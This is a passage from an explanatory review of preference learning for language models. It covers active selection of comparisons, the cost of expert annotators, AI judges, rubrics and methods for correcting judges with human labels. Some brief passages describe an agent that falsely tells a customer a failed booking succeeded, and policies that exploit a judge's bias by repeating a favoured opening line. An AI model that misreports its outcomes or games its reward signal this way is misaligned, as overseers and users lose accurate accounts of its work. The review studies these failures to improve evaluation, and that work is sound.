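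An ablation supports the routing rule. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the evaluator but chose them at random, the average win rate was lower at every number of judgements they compared. By the ensemble formula above, the pairs AERO sent to the evaluator were also about twice as informative as the pairs it labelled itself.

The ensemble's labels were less reliable than the agreement between its reward models might suggest. In a separate check, they matched the evaluator's answers on 4,876 of 6,381 pairs, or 76.4%. The reward models share a main network and learn from the same answers, so they can agree and still be wrong. The labels also contain no new human information, since they come from applying the already trained ensemble to more prompts.

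AERO needs fewer judgements than online DPO but more computing. Across three runs with the smallest model, AERO used about 81,800 judgements and 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO used about 192,000 judgements and 67 GPU-hours. At $0.50 a judgement and $3 a GPU-hour, AERO would save about $55,000 on judgements and add about $280 in computing costs. It would save less if the judgements were cheap AI labels.

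### Encouraging the policy to write unfamiliar answers

Choosing among the policy's answers helps only if some of them are informative. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed what the policy writes. Their method, DEPO, describes the difference between two answers with a list of 512 numbers, ψ, taken from a language model's internal activity. It then adds a bonus to the DPO objective, based on

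b = γ × √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where γ sets the size of the bonus and V is a matrix that records which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered. Suppose V starts at 1 in every direction, and people have made 99 comparisons between answers that differ only in length, each with a ψ of length 1. V is now 100 in that direction, so a further difference in length gives a b of 0.1γ. A difference in tone, which no comparison has covered, gives γ. The bonus discourages the policy from abandoning a kind of answer after only a few unfavourable judgements.

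After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DEPO won 92.8% of comparisons with the original model on general prompts. The figure was 91.2% with ordinary DPO, and 91.6% and 92.4% with two other exploration methods. On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO scored 41.6% and the others between 36.1% and 40.1%. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, so the experiment shows a small gain in quality rather than a reduction in the judgements needed. DEPO's comparisons covered a wider range of differences, as Zhang and colleagues intended. A reward model supplied the preferences, as in the other recent experiments.

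### When random choice works as well

Not every recent test favours active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters and AI evaluators of varying quality. Active selection improved win rates negligibly, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's answers are already informative enough for random selection to work well.

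This result doesn't rule out the approach of DeepMind and AERO, because it came from a different selection rule. That rule picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in reward according to the policy itself. A large gap means that the policy already clearly favors one answer, so these are not the pairs on which an ensemble would disagree. Oh and colleagues tested no other rule. Their method did prevent some training runs from collapsing. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 10 points on standard benchmarks with random selection and none with active selection.

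### Would the gains survive real evaluators?

The DeepMind and AERO experiments used simulated evaluators, which never got tired, changed their standards or misread a question. AERO's evaluator was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same pair. DeepMind's evaluator chose randomly, but with probabilities that exactly followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumes. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people because their evaluator is much larger than the model in training and makes correspondingly complex choices. But its size doesn't make it behave like a group of people with different values.

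Results were less encouraging in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which used crowdworkers' real preferences on 12 simulated control tasks. Its active selection method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks, but did so badly on two that it looked worse overall than the same method with random selection. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a single reward model couldn't represent. An ensemble's predictions may keep differing on comparisons that people disagree about, however many answers it is trained on.

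Active selection could also give people harder questions, which they may answer less reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants often changed their minds about answers they had called only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. A selection rule that favours close calls would collect more of the judgements they left out of testing. If people answered 20% of random pairs wrongly but 35% of selected ones, the most information an answer could carry would fall from 0.28 bits to 0.07, and a tenfold reduction in judgements could shrink to about 2.4-fold. If the selected pairs also took 50% longer, the reduction in human time would be about 1.6-fold.

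These error rates are invented, and the evidence on whether selected pairs are harder is indirect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read answers before choosing between them. Longer reading paths that looped back over the text were associated with disagreement between annotators, so contested pairs may well take more time. But *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that difficulty for models need not match difficulty for people. The uncertainty estimates common in active selection didn't match disagreement between annotators either.

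As a partial safeguard, AERO calculates the average of H(each prediction) across the ensemble before choosing a pair, and discards any pair whose average is above 0.6. H uses natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69, and a value above 0.6 corresponds to a predicted chance of winning between 29% and 71%. This removes pairs for which the individual reward models predict close to 50%, but keeps those for which they make confident, conflicting predictions. DeepMind's variance rule has a similar effect, because the variance is zero when every model predicts 50%.

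The filter had only a modest effect in AERO's experiments. It reduced the number of training examples by about 5.5%, and win rates were slightly higher in the second half of training. It might matter more with real people, because AERO's simulated evaluator had a fixed answer to every pair, so none were real toss-ups. However, the filter relies on the reward models' estimates of how close each comparison is. It can't detect a pair that every model rates as clear but that divides people, or one that takes a housing lawyer to judge.

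For pairs that need expertise, a developer can choose the evaluator as well as the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that do both, sending each comparison to the person whose answer should be most useful. A developer could check whether selected pairs are harder by timing answers and repeating some pairs without telling evaluators. If the same session mixed random and selected pairs, the differences in error rate and seconds per answer would show how much of the benefit of selection remains after accounting for any added difficulty.

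## Combining scarce human judgements with automated judges

People can judge only a small share of what a policy writes, however well a developer chooses the comparisons. Automated judges now score most of the rest. Programs check what can be tested mechanically, such as whether code passes its tests, and AI judges score much of what programs can't check. People write the principles and scoring guides that the AI judges apply, settle hard cases and audit the verdicts.

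### What AI companies still pay people to do

No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for such work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article. One of them, a former journalist, worked on a project for Mercor, which sells training data. She wrote questions users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. In her next job, she graded chatbots' conversations with users on tone and how well the chatbots followed instructions.

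Experts cost much more than the crowdworkers of earlier projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. 茄子 (2026) relays these figures from The Information in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

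These press figures don't separate judgements from other kinds of training data. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that demand has moved from simple labels to tasks, simulated work environments and verifiers (programs or models that check results). Buyers run ablations to see whether a dataset improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. Even checks that look objective need auditing. OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a spot check of 138 tasks found substantive problems in 59.4% of them.

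### From written principles to a reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a person's written principle can replace thousands of individual verdicts. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. A simple form works as follows:

1. A person writes a principle, such as "Prefer the summary whose facts match the post."
2. The policy writes two summaries of a post.
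3. An AI judge reads the principle, the post and both summaries, and gives a probability that A is better.
4. A reward model, or the policy itself under DPO, trains on that probability as if people had voted in that proportion.

The principle applies to every pair, so one badly worded principle can cause the same error throughout the data.

A scoring guide, or rubric, breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For the flatmate post, it might give 3 points for mentioning the two months' rent, 2 for the shared lease and 1 for using fewer than 25 words. Summary A earns all 6 points and the vague summary B earns 1, so their rewards are 1 and 0.17. The judge only has to check each criterion, but a summary gets no credit for anything the guide leaves out.

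### Judges that reason before scoring

Several recent AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. EvalPlanner plans its evaluation before carrying it out, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles and combines several critiques, and J1 and RM-R1 were trained to reason using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, used a simpler method on much more data. They trained their judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples with known verdicts. For each example, the model wrote four judgements, and they trained it on one that reached the right verdict. If none did, they discarded the example.

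JudgeBench tests automated judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders, and counts a judge as right only if it picks the better answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%. FARE with 20 billion parameters scored 64%, compared with 60% for J1 and 57% for EvalPlanner, which both have 70 billion. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 scored 85%, so specialised training had not made these smaller judges as accurate as a strong general model.

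FARE also helped train a policy on questions with known answers. A program that compares text exactly would reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2", while an AI judge can recognise that they are equal. With FARE as the verifier, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2, compared with about 39.6 using text matching. But the judge's task was fairly easy because it had the correct answer to compare with.

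### Training a judge without human labels

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) made pairs of answers with a known winner without human comparisons. Suppose a user asks whether they must pay their flatmate's share of the rent. A model answers this question, then invents a related one, such as how to remove a flatmate from a lease, and answers that too. The second answer may be excellent, but it doesn't address the user's question, so the first should win.

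The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote 15 judgements of each pair. The researchers kept one that picked the intended winner, fine-tuned the original model on these judgements, and used the fine-tuned model to write judgements for the next round. People still wrote the questions, about 20,000 of which came from real conversations with ChatGPT.

After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model reached 85.6% when trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's choices, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.8% to 78.9%. The artificial pairs may explain the difference, because a judge trained on them learns to notice answers that miss the question but learns little about which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

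Xu and colleagues point out that this method produces only pairwise comparisons, from a fixed generator and fewer than 25,000 questions. For part of FARE's training data, they instead sampled up to 20 answers per question from 12 different models and graded them against known solutions. This gives a wider range of mistakes but requires questions with known solutions.

### Scoring guides induced from outcomes

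Developers can also derive the scoring guide from examples of success and failure. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this for AI agents that handle customer service requests. A program checked the final state of the database to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general hand-written guide and repeats three steps:

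1. A judge applies the current guide to some labelled attempts.
2. A model reads the attempts that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the guide.
3. The program keeps the new guide if it does at least as well as the best so far on a separate validation set.

The judge's parameters never change, and people can read and edit the resulting guide. The final guide had five criteria, including error-free tool use and confirmation that the request had been fulfilled. In one test, the booking tool returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this attempt with the general guide and failed it with the induced one.

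On 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed, the induced guide reduced the number of failed attempts that the judge passed from 9 to 6. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With either guide, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successes, and failing every attempt would have been more accurate (84%).

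The experiment tested the guides for evaluation and did not use them in training. If the induced guide were used as a reward, 20% of successes and 11.5% of failures would pass, so succeeding would raise an agent's expected reward by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points under the general guide. The difference is in an encouraging direction but depends on only three attempts.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human judgements

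A developer can measure an AI judge's average error on a small sample and subtract it from the judge's score on everything else. The estimate is

average AI score on all items + average of (human score − AI score) on a random subset

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 summaries, and people check a random sample of 400. People reject 50 that the judge approved and approve 10 that it rejected. The average difference between the human and AI judgements is (10 − 50)/400 = −0.10, so the corrected approval rate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

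The correction removes the judge's average bias relative to people, and the corrected estimate can also be more precise than one based on the 400 human judgements alone. In this example, its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the human judgements, so adding the AI scores improves precision as much as adding about 170 human judgements would. The improvement depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Here they disagree on 15% of the summaries. If they disagreed on more than about 22%, with the same average difference, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human judgements alone.

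A more general version avoids this problem by giving the AI scores a weight λ:

human average + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the AI judge. If the subset is random, the two AI averages have the same expected value, so λ affects the noise but not the bias.

The summaries that people check must be chosen at random. If people checked only the ones that looked suspicious, the average difference might be −0.30, and the estimate would fall to 0.50. Comparisons picked by active selection therefore can't serve as the random subset unless the developer adjusts for how likely each was to be chosen.

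### ABC-Align: accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same idea to training. Instead of average scores, they combine three gradients: one from the human labels, one from AI labels on the same examples, and one from AI labels on a much larger set. The update is

a × human gradient + b × AI gradient on the large set + (1 − a − b) × AI gradient on the human-labelled examples

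With a at 1, the AI judge's bias cancels out on average. But then a limited number of human labels also limits how precise the update can be, however many AI labels there are. ABC-Align lets a fall below 1, which admits a share 1 − a of the bias in exchange for less noise. With unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI bias, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch, and S is the part of the human labels' noise that the AI labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, then a is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. At 100 labels, the average squared error is half of what the best unbiased combination could achieve. The developer doesn't know B or S, so the method adjusts a and b during training, using estimates from the human-labelled examples.

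In a DPO experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 72% of held-out pairs when 5% of the training pairs had trusted labels. Simply pooling trusted and AI labels gave 67%, and an earlier unbiased method gave 69%. Training on trusted labels alone reached 68% even when 30% of the pairs had them.

These results are less informative about human judgement than they seem. The trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. The "AI labels" were the same preferences with 10% flipped at random, whereas a real AI judge makes systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers.

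Frankel and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from real judges, again with 5% trusted labels. When the judge agreed with the trusted labels 66% of the time, ABC-Align reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% from using only the trusted labels and 64% from pooling both sets. However, ABC-Align reached 71% even when the judge was an untrained model that agreed with the trusted labels only half the time. Labels from such a judge should contain almost no useful information, so some of the gain may come from another effect of the method, such as less overfitting.

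### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of output pairs, but training soon produces outputs unlike those in the set. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether this accuracy still predicts the quality of the policy trained with the judge. A generative reward model is an AI judge that writes its verdict as text instead of outputting a score.

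Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to pick the winner of each pair. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller answer-only judges, which give just a verdict, and smaller reasoning judges, which think first and were trained with reinforcement learning. They used each small judge in online DPO to train policies to write short stories, and rated those stories with the reference judge.

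The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, so the reference judge would prefer the better policy's story about 67% of the time. Similarly, an earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

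To see how this can happen, suppose one judge errs on 17% of pairs, mostly by favouring stories with a particular opening line, and another errs on 20% at random. The first is more accurate on human stories, where that opening is rare. But a policy can learn to use the opening every time, while it can't exploit the second judge's errors because they follow no pattern. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish whether something like this caused their result.

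The reference judge was an answer-only model from the same family, so it may also have favoured judges like itself. In a check with a larger judge from that family, the answer-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The study gives good reason to test a judge by training a policy with it, but weaker evidence that developers should avoid reasoning judges.

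Judge size had a clearer effect. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, larger answer-only judges gave better results, up to the largest size tested, 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing which problems need a supplied answer

A program can check answers to some tasks, but only once someone has supplied the correct answer. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how to train on mathematics problems when a developer can buy answers to only some of them. The usual substitute for a missing answer is a majority vote, in which the policy attempts a problem several times and training rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer.

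Training on these votes alone worked at first and then collapsed. The policy became more confident in its errors, so the votes became less accurate, which reinforced the errors. When the researchers removed the problems whose votes were wrong, training remained stable.

A purchased answer is most useful when it changes the training signal the most. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12 and three answer 15. A majority vote rewards the five that answered 12. If 15 is correct, the true answer reverses the sign of every advantage, and the distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.7. If no attempt is correct, the true advantages are all zero and the distance is 2.8. If 12 is correct, the distance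 is 0 and the purchased answer doesn't change the training signal.

The developer can't calculate this distance before buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE trains on the votes it rates most reliable. Another predicts the distance for the remaining problems. The developer buys answers to those with the largest predicted distances and drops the rest.

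| Average score on six benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Answers to a random 20%, votes for the rest | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, answers to 20% | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Answers to all problems | 41.1 | 44.6 |

For the larger model, CARE with a fifth of the answers came within one point of training on all of them. Adding answers for a random 20% of the problems hardly helped, because wrong votes on the other problems still caused a collapse. AERO also labels some of its own data, but CARE's results show that dropping doubtful labels can matter as much as obtaining good ones. The answers came from an existing dataset, so the experiment measures how many answers the method needs but not what experts would charge or how often they would be wrong.

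### How strong is the case for AI judges?

Automated judges are much faster than people. A typical training run in the story experiment used about 88,000 pairs, which a person would need nearly 6,000 hours to judge at four minutes a pair.

With fixed settings, an AI judge can give the same verdict every time it receives the same text, whereas people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. But changing the order of two answers can change the AI judge's verdict. On a set of human-labelled pairs, the self-taught judge was right 71.0% of the time on average across both orders, but right in both orders for only 60.6% of pairs, so it reversed its choice on about 21% of them. Asking in both orders and discarding contradictions, as Raychev and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doubles the number of verdicts needed.

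A consistent judge can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour longer answers and their own writing. Correcting a judge with human verdicts can't remove biases it picked up from people, because the correction uses those verdicts as the truth.

The strongest evidence that a policy and its judge can miss the same errors is the collapse of training on majority votes, where the policy was in effect its own judge. The agents in the RubricForge experiment came from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, which may be one reason the judge accepted some of their false reports of success. Neither experiment shows how large the problem is when the judge is a much stronger model from another developer.

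Both experiments improved results by using information from outside the model, which was correct answers in one and the state of a database in the other. For legal advice, the equivalent is a lawyer's review. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spent six minutes on each answer, checking 150 approved answers from each of two versions of a model would cost about $12,000.
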